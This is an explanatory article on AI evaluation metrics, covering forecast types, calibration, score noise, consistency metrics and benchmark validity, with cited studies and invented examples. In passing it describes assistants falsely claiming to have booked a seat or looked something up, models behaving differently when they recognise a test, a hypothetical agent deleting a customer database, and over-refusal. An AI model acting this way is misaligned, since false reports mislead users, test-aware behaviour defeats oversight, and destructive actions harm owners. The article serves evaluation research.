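# Choosing and Combining AI Evaluation Metrics to Predict Behaviour in Deployment

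## What does it mean for a test to predict how an AI system behaves in use?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system does under conditions that a tester controls. Developers test their systems before release, buyers compare the results when they choose a product, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that involve such tests. A test result matters mostly as evidence of how the system will behave in later use, when people make requests that nobody wrote for a test, but that evidence is often weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged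 into main* (2026) that maintainers of open-source software would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular coding test.

### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria a task, and each attempt at it a trial. During a test, the model works inside a **harness**, the software that provides its prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits. The article distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and take actions, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and records every step. Where the difference is unimportant, "harness" covers both.

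A **grader** then decides whether the output counts as a success or a misbehaviour. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. Programs are fast and cheap but reject good answers in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard but cost the most. The result also depends on what the grader checks. For example, a flight-booking assistant may say it has booked a seat when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the conversation would pass this trial, although checking the database would show that the assistant failed.

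A **metric** is a rule that turns the recorded behaviour into a number. The usual metric is the share of trials that succeed, but others can be calculated from the same record. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the rest. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first figure is the relevant one for someone who can throw away bad drafts, and the second for a company whose customers see every attempt.

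A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adds a public leaderboard to the definition, since ranking systems is much of a benchmark's purpose.

All of this happens before **deployment**, the use of a released system by real users or inside an organisation. The **criterion** is the quantity in deployment that the metric is meant to predict. Choosing it is the tester's first job, but people often skip this step, even though a score of 60% doesn't predict anything in particular without a criterion.

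### Two running cases

The first case is a coding assistant. A user describes a bug, the assistant submits a change to the code, and a maintainer (a person who decides what goes into the project) accepts the change or sends it back. The criterion is the share of changes that maintainers accept. The test is a benchmark of old bugs with an automated grader, which passes changes that make the failing checks succeed and break nothing else.

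The other case is a chat assistant, where the criterion is how often a given misbehaviour occurs. Suppose the assistant sometimes claims to have looked something up when it has not. Such replies can be counted per 100,000 responses, which is close to the unit that *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses for OpenAI's chat models. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, or one reply in 5,000, most users would never notice the problem, but a product that gives ten million replies a day would produce 2,000 false claims daily.

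The two cases match the distinction that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws between what a model can do and how it is likely to behave. Forecasts about the same model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Level, ordering and change

People use test scores to make three kinds of forecast and seldom say which one they mean. A *level* forecast is that the score itself will hold in use, so an assistant that solved 60% of the tasks on the test will solve about 60% in use. An *ordering* forecast is only that the ranking will hold, so if A beat B on the test, A will beat B in use. A *change* forecast is that a difference between two versions of one system will go in the same direction in use, so if the new release misbehaved more on the test than the last one, it will misbehave more in use.

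An invented example shows how much test results can differ from behaviour in use. Four coding assistants take two tests. One uses an automated grader, and in the other a panel of experienced programmers reads a sample of each assistant's code. Later, someone counts how many of each assistant's changes real maintainers accept.

| Assistant | Passes automated grader | Passes panel | Accepted in use |
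|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 43% | 44% |
| B | 70% | 33% | 36% |
| C | 60% | 34% | 31% |
| D | 50% | 24% | 22% |

The automated grader ranks the four systems correctly but overstates every level by 28 to 36 points. The panel comes within three points of every level but swaps B and C. The automated grader is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between B and C, while the panel is more useful to a manager estimating how many hours maintainers will lose to rejected code.

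A's developer then releases a new version. It passes the automated grader 84% of the time, up from 80%, but its code is longer and harder to read, and maintainers accept only 41% of it, down from 44%. The automated grader still correctly ranks A above B, C and D, but the rise in A's score wrongly predicts that maintainers will accept more of its code.

Predicting a change is, strictly, predicting how two versions of a system rank. It deserves its own name because it is usually harder than other rankings. Successive releases tend to differ little, and the developer may have altered a property that the grader misses. It also calls for different tasks. Anthropic recommends regression tests, which are sets of tasks that the system already handles, with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Such a set is good for detecting when one product gets worse, but nearly useless for ranking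 four good products, because all of them would score close to the top.

A test can also predict changes in how often a behaviour occurs in use even when it can't predict the rate itself. Suppose a set of difficult prompts always draws out 50 times as many false claims from the chat assistant as ordinary use does. The rate on the test would be far too high as a forecast of the rate in use, but when one doubled, the other would too.

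### Rank correlation and calibration

Rank correlation puts a number on an ordering forecast. The common version, Spearman's rho, replaces each score by its rank and takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each system. With *n* systems and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the two rankings have little relation. For the automated grader every *d* is zero, so ρ = 1. The panel swaps B and C, putting C second and B third, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

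With so few systems, these values are weaker evidence than they look. Four assistants have 24 possible orders, and four of those orders reach 0.8 or more against any fixed ranking. A test with no connection to the criterion would do at least as well as the panel one time in six. Rho also falls by the same amount whichever two neighbours are swapped. If both versions of A are ranked with B, C and D, the automated grader gets a high rho of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, even though the one pair it puts in the wrong order is the pair A's developer has to choose between.

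Calibration is the corresponding idea for levels, and it means that forecast numbers match observed ones. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Likewise, if a well-calibrated forecast gives each of 200 code changes a 70% chance of acceptance, maintainers will accept about 140 of them.

When an event is rare, a forecast can be wrong by a small amount in absolute terms but a large amount in relative terms. Suppose a developer forecasts 20 false claims per 100,000 responses and then counts 60. The difference is only 0.04 percentage points, but the assistant misbehaves three times as often as the developer expected. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller, which gives an error of 3 here. They distinguish this error from "directional accuracy", which is whether the rate rises or falls as forecast.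 They say that strong calibration would also get the direction right, but this holds only while the error is smaller than the change. If the old rate was 20, the forecast 22 and the new rate 19, the forecast is only about a sixth too high, but it predicts a rise when the rate actually fell.

A forecast can be well calibrated on average without ranking the systems at all. Someone who forecasts 33% acceptance for each of the four assistants in the table gets the average right but doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The opposite fault, good ranking with poor calibration, is easier to correct. Halving the automated grader's scores gives 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, all within four points of the true rates. But the factor of one half has to come from past deployments, and halving doesn't correct the predicted direction of change between the old and new versions of A. Half of the new A's 84% is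 42%, a point away from the true 41%, but the corrected forecast still shows an improvement where there was a decline.

### Where a forecast can break

A test score supports a claim about deployment only if certain assumptions hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge, in which each assumption is a span and one failed span can bring down the conclusion. Four assumptions matter most when forecasting how a system behaves in use.

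A benchmark score can mispredict performance in use if the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the mix in use. Suppose half of the coding benchmark consists of small fixes, of which assistant A solves 80%, and half of large changes, of which it solves 40%. Its score is 60%. If only one task in five at a particular company is a small fix, A's expected success rate there is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48%, even though its success rate on each kind of task is unchanged. The ranking of two assistants can also change. Assistant B, which solves 60% of small fixes and 50% of large changes, scores 55% on the benchmark, below A, but its expected success rate at the company is 52%, above A's. Differences in the mix of tasks are common. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes real tasks as typically more complex and more varied than test items.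 For chat assistants the mismatch is often deliberate, since testers collect prompts that are likely to provoke failures.

*The conditions of the test* may differ from those in use. A benchmark may give the coding assistant one attempt, whereas a real maintainer would comment and let it try again. The test harness may also offer better or worse tools than the product. Evaluation awareness complicates tests of the chat assistant, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A low rate of misbehaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about conversations in which nothing suggests a test.

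An automated grader can pass code that no maintainer would want. It can also fail good work. Anthropic's engineers mention tasks whose instructions didn't specify where to put a file, even though the grader checked for it in one particular place. When misbehaviour is rare, even a small rate of grading errors can produce more false alarms than real cases. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies raises about 100 false alarms per 100,000 responses. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 20 per 100,000, the measured rate will be around 120.

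*The rule that combines results* can hide a change in behaviour. Suppose one release of the chat assistant produces 100 mild and 2 severe misbehaviours per 100,000 responses, and the next produces 60 mild and 10 severe. The total falls from 102 to 70, which looks like progress, but severe cases have become five times as common. Averages over tasks or months can hide a change in the same way.

### Reliability and validity

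Psychologists and educational testers have dealt with these problems for a century, and AI evaluators have adopted their terms. *Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. If the coding assistant scores 60% on Monday and 52% on Tuesday with nothing changed, a three-point gap between two assistants is weak evidence that one is better.

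*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency (the "construct") it claims to measure. A "software engineering" benchmark that contains only small bug fixes measures a narrower ability than its name suggests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, points out that a test can be highly reliable, giving the same score every time, and still measure the wrong thing.

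*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test score forecasts a criterion measured separately from the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the term to AI agents, with performance in deployment as the criterion. A test can have predictive validity for a while without much construct validity. For example, a general-knowledge quiz might rank coding assistants correctly because larger models happen to be better at both general knowledge and coding, but the ranking would fail once a developer built a small model that was good only at code.

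None of these is a permanent property of a test. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following a long line of work on educational tests, treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score. The automated grader in the table is valid for ranking the four assistants but not for predicting how much of their code maintainers will accept. Anyone using a benchmark described as valid therefore needs to know which inferences it supports.

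### Average cases and worst cases

The criteria so far have been averages over ordinary use. To forecast an average, a tester wants tasks that resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, ideally a random sample of it. Such a sample is poor at finding rare, dangerous behaviour. Suppose the chat assistant gives a dangerous reply once in a million responses. A random sample of 100,000 responses would contain no such reply about nine times in ten, yet a product that gives ten million responses a day would produce about ten of them daily.

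So testers also run stress tests, using prompts chosen or written to provoke the failure. If 40 of 500 such prompts succeed, the tester learns that the failure is possible and what triggers it. The 8% success rate does not mean that 8,000 of every 100,000 replies in use will be dangerous. To estimate the rate in use, the tester would have to know how often real users send similar prompts, and a tester who wrote the prompts usually doesn't know that.

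The coding assistant also needs both kinds of test. A manager can use its average acceptance rate to judge whether it is worth paying for, but that rate doesn't show whether the assistant would ever delete a customer database to make an error message go away. To find that out, someone has to build a situation in which deleting the database would work.

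## How repeatable is a score, and how does noise limit what it can predict?

Low reliability makes it harder for a benchmark to detect small differences between two assistants, and limits how well its scores can predict their behaviour in use.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains a few hundred of the many problems its builders could have picked, and a different selection would have produced a different score. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, show how large this effect is in small tests. They took 107 systems with known scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, and estimated each score from a few randomly chosen tasks. The estimates were off by an average of 17.5 points with 5 tasks and 8.2 points with 20. Five tasks gave a less accurate estimate than guessing the average score of systems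 that used other models, which was off by 13.9 points.

The model's own outputs vary too. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness, because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers differ from run to run, and a small early difference can lead to a different solution. Temperature zero also cut the share of tasks that one model, DeepSWE-preview, solved in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. A test meant to predict behaviour in deployment should therefore use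 the product's own temperature and deal with the noise in other ways.

Prompt wording usually matters less. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But Messing also cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points. The harness can also have a large effect. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. That gap would appear again on every run, so it isn't chance, but it adds error to the forecast if the test and the product use different harnesses.

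Two graders may also disagree about whether the same reply is safe, and the same product may score differently from one week to the next.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a tester runs each of *n* tasks once and a share *p* of them succeed. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that share, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so here it is 70% plus or minus 4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks.

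Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Under that assumption, the formula accounts for chance in both the selection of tasks and the answers. Running each task several times reduces only the variation in the answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester must average the answers to each task before computing the standard error, because counting four answers to each of 500 tasks as 2,000 independent results would make the margin of error too narrow.

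In the ten-run data, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its better harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run at that score. Since variances add, these figures suggest that roughly half of the total variance came from differences in the model's answers between runs and half from the choice of tasks.

### Comparing two assistants on the same tasks

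Suppose assistant A scores 71% and assistant B 69% on the same 500 tasks. If they had taken separate random sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √((0.71 × 0.29 + 0.69 × 0.31)/500), or 2.9 points. But a benchmark that happens to contain many hard bugs lowers both scores, and most of that shared luck cancels when the tester compares the assistants task by task. Say A alone solves 6% of the tasks, B alone solves 4%, and on the other 90% they both succeed or both fail. The standard error of the difference is then

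√((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²)/500) = 1.4 points.

The margin is still 2.8 points either way, so A's 2-point lead could be chance. If A alone had solved 7% and B alone 3%, the 4-point lead would exceed the margin for the paired comparison but not the 5.7-point margin for separate samples.

These two assistants are more alike than most pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, which here would be 2 points. It also found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks, so repeated runs are well worth doing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers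 this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Comparing many models at once, as leaderboards do, also raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Six models make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold there is a good chance that at least one pair will look different by luck alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. It concludes that claims about their ranking hold up only when the analysis allows for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

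A tester can work out beforehand how much data a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% significance threshold requires about 7.84*v*/δ² tasks, where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single task. With Miller's example value of *v* = 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks. If the benchmark is fixed, the tester can run it repeatedly instead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, in a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not whether it would also do better on 500 new ones.

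The same arithmetic applies to the criterion, which often needs an even larger sample. In the invented example of assistant A, maintainers accepted 44% of the old version's changes and 41% of the new version's. Users bring different bugs to each version, so the results can't be paired. Detecting the drop would take about 4,250 changes from each version, so a small project might never notice it.

### Tasks that come in groups

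All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. Fifty passages with ten questions each therefore provide less information than 500 unrelated questions. A clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for how much scores within a group vary together.

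Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Treating items as independent may also understate the error on coding benchmarks that take dozens of bugs from one project, and on samples of chat replies that include many from the same conversation.

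### Average success and consistency

Two assistants can have the same average and still differ in how dependably they do any particular task. Two metrics from the earlier example of three attempts at a task bring this out. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over tasks, so they depend on how the failures are spread. Three invented assistants each succeed in 90% of attempts:

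| Assistant | Success on each task | Mean | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| F | 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| G | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For E, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For F, it is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, or about 0.58. G never fails on nine tasks in ten, so a company that knew which kind of task G can't do could send those requests to a person. That wouldn't work for E, because it could fail on any task.

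pass^k is about repeats of the *same* task. If a user brings eight different tasks, picked at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.43 for each of the three assistants. Consistency in this sense therefore matters most to a business whose customers make the same few requests over and over.

To estimate these metrics, the tester runs each task *m* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵, or 0.33. This shortcut is too high on average because overestimating the success rate raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that multiplying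 success rates is right only when runs are independent, which they often aren't. For example, an outage of a shared tool could make several runs fail together.

A manager estimating how many code changes maintainers will accept needs the plain average. pass@k is appropriate only when someone can easily recognise a good draft. For unattended work, such as an agent that issues refunds, pass^k is suitable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable on its own. For finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing and adding runs where mistakes would cost more.

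### How consistent agents were in tests in 2026

In the ten-run study of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview had a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 under 1%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Subtracting its actual pass^5 from its pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five attempts have mixed results, about 37%. For Devstral-2, with a mean of 63.5%, that share was 27%. Both are open models below the frontier. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly sorts tasks for agents that operate a computer's screen into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

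Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They ran each agent five times on every task with the same wording, and also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction. They measured outcome consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of the five attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 when all five outcomes are the same and near 0 when successes and failures are about equal.

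Consistency was modest for every model, including the newest. A broader reliability score also covers robustness to rewording and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Most models handled injected tool errors well, but several did worse on rephrased instructions.

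Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more, but the measure itself may explain part of the result, since a model that fails every time scores a perfect 1. With only five attempts, a task that an agent really solves half the time would also average 0.2 on this measure instead of 0. With only 26 customer-service tasks, a 70% success rate from single runs has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The slow overall trend is better supported than any comparison between two models.

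Individual cases can be more extreme. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 three times in a row. These examples don't show how often either pattern occurs.

### How far graders agree

Raw agreement between graders is a poor guide to reliability when most answers should get the same verdict. In a sample that Messing took from the safety benchmark AILuminate, 94% of replies were safe. Two graders who each flagged 6% of replies at random would agree about 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and random verdicts give about 0. If the two graders disagreed on 6% of replies, against the 11.3% expected by chance, alpha would be only 0.47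 despite 94% agreement.

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for a benchmark on maintaining industrial machinery. Two experts rated 30 of its scenarios on four-point scales for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer, with alphas of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.82. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, rated the same scenarios with the same instructions and reached an alpha of only 0.61. It rated the scenarios as more realistic and less difficult than the experts did.

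This evidence is narrower than the general warning about language-model graders that Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) draw from it in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. The raters judged test scenarios rather than agents' work, and both experts belonged to the group that wrote the scenarios. Patel and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result for a program that checks an agent's actions against a human-annotated plan without using a language model. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs it passed were real successes, and it passed 95% of all real successes.

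When graders disagree, adding test items doesn't remove the uncertainty their disagreement adds to the score. Messing had three language models grade 141 AILuminate replies and split the variance of the average score into its sources. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8%, disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. If graders differ in strictness by a standard deviation of 3 points and the score is 70%, going from 500 items to 5,000 shrinks the usual margin of error from 4 points to 1.3, but the true margin, which includes the choice of grader, falls only from about 7 to 6. The usual standard errors in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

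Averaging over several graders reduces noise. Using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error of the safety score by 49% at nine times the cost, while a design at 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5%. Grader strictness matters less when comparing two assistants, because a grader who is equally strict with both leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. However, if the grader prefers one assistant's style, the comparison is still biased. Agreement between graders doesn't prove they are right either, since the whole panel may favour long answers.

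### What noise does to a correlation

Noise also makes a good test look like a poor predictor. Here, reliability means the share of the variance in scores across systems that comes from lasting differences between them. Suppose the true scores of a group of assistants have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability is 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86. If the assistants' true scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same test would have a reliability of 0.5.

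A standard formula from psychological testing gives the effect on a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion).

The observed correlation between a benchmark and the criterion it is meant to predict equals their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the benchmark and 0.6 for the criterion, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.52. Someone who saw only the 0.52 might conclude that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, but with these reliabilities even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as only 0.65.

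The criterion is noisier than the test here, though evaluators tend to spend their effort on the test. Raising the criterion's reliability to 0.9 would lift the observed correlation to 0.63, compared with 0.59 if the test's reliability were raised to 0.9 instead. If maintainers have judged 100 changes from each assistant, an acceptance rate of 40% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which may be as large as the differences between the assistants.

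A buyer wants to predict an assistant's long-run acceptance rate, so noise in the past acceptance data doesn't affect her, but she has only the noisy test score to predict it from. The relevant correlation for her is 0.8 × √0.7, or 0.67, so 0.52 understates how useful the test is to her and 0.8 overstates it.

The formula holds only if the errors in the test and the criterion are unrelated. If the same language model grades both the benchmark and the replies in deployment, its biases affect both sets of scores, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

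## How can one test whether a benchmark measures and predicts what it claims to?

Testing a benchmark's construct validity means checking whether its scores relate to other scores as they should if it measures the ability it is named for. Testing its predictive validity means comparing its scores with the outcome it is meant to predict. AI researchers have published little evidence of either kind, and most of it compares benchmarks with other benchmarks.

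### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe many traits directly. They can't, for example, check an anxiety test against a direct measurement of anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging such tests by a network of predictions. If a theory predicts that anxious people sleep badly and do worse under time pressure, people with high scores on the test should do both. A failed prediction is evidence against the test, the theory or both.

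Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in 1959. Tests of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods (*convergent* evidence), and tests of different traits should agree less, even when they use the same method (*discriminant* evidence). Agreement alone isn't enough, because ten honesty benchmarks would also agree if they all measured reading comprehension.

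Ideally, the tester measures every trait by every method. Suppose a group of chat assistants takes four tests, two of honesty and two of refusing harmful requests. One test of each trait is multiple-choice, and in the other a language model grades a conversation. These correlations are invented:

| Pair of tests | Same trait? | Same format? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (multiple-choice) and honesty (conversation) | Yes | No | 0.35 |
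| Refusal (multiple-choice) and refusal (conversation) | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| Honesty and refusal, both multiple-choice | No | Yes | 0.70 |
| Honesty and refusal, both conversation | No | Yes | 0.65 |

Here the format explains more of the difference in scores than the trait does. An assistant that scores high on the multiple-choice honesty test is probably good at multiple-choice safety questions, but its score is weak evidence about how honest it is in conversation.

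Samuel Messick later extended the idea of validity to the consequences of using a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka bring a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing to AI benchmarks: state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A buyer might want to infer that maintainers at her company will accept more code from assistant A than from assistant B. One condition is that the benchmark's grader rejects code that her maintainers would reject. If the evidence shows this only for small fixes, she should limit her conclusion to small fixes.

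### How often benchmark builders provide evidence

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. They narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with the help of a language model. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and annotated them.

Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared their benchmark with others on a similar topic, which could provide convergent evidence, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

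Many of the problems begin with the design. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but experts would dispute nearly half of those definitions, including those of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on material that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students take it without calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

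These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently annotated 46 of the articles, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 and those that companies published outside the conferences.

### Do benchmarks of the same concept agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its own paper said it measured, giving similar descriptions the same label. For example, "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety dataset" both became *safety detection*. For benchmarks from HELM, an earlier collection, they used HELM's categories where these existed. The four capability concepts, covering 17 benchmarks in total, were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation.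 The seven safety concepts, covering the other 39, were refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), bias, ethics, privacy, safety detection and unsafe behaviour.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best model from the median one, and the other four seemed to rank models by whether they followed the answer format. In bAbI, one of the second four, models are told to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that obeyed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all of them.

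For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two. They also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, using a statistical model that uses an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the AI model will answer correctly. They fitted the statistical model to each pair of benchmarks twice, first with a single ability for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. If separate abilities don't improve predictions of held-out answers, the two benchmarks probably measure much the same thing. They measured the accuracy of the predictions using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

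| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Within knowledge | 0.002 |
| Within over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Between reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Within capability concepts overall | 0.012 |
| Within reasoning | 0.016 |
| Within refusal | 0.021 |
| Within safety concepts overall | 0.032 |
| Between refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models consistently, which is good convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence is poor, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Separate "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may therefore measure nearly the same thing.

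Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. Correlations between benchmarks that shared the label of refusal, safety detection or bias varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative.

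Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of benchmark ranked models in nearly opposite orders. The study presents this as evidence that they measure different concepts. But a strong negative correlation would also appear if both measured one trait, general caution, and scored it in opposite directions. The high figure in the table can't distinguish between these explanations, because the single-ability statistical model can't represent an inverse relationship. Either way, a developer needs both benchmarks, because a rise in refusals is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests.

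The format of the test mattered as well. Race and gender scores from the same bias benchmark were more alike than race scores from different benchmarks. In a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted a high correlation better than sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the regression distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model grader and all others, the effect of concept disappeared. However, the data can hardly separate the effect of the grader from that of the concept, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language-model grader and none of the reasoning benchmarks did.

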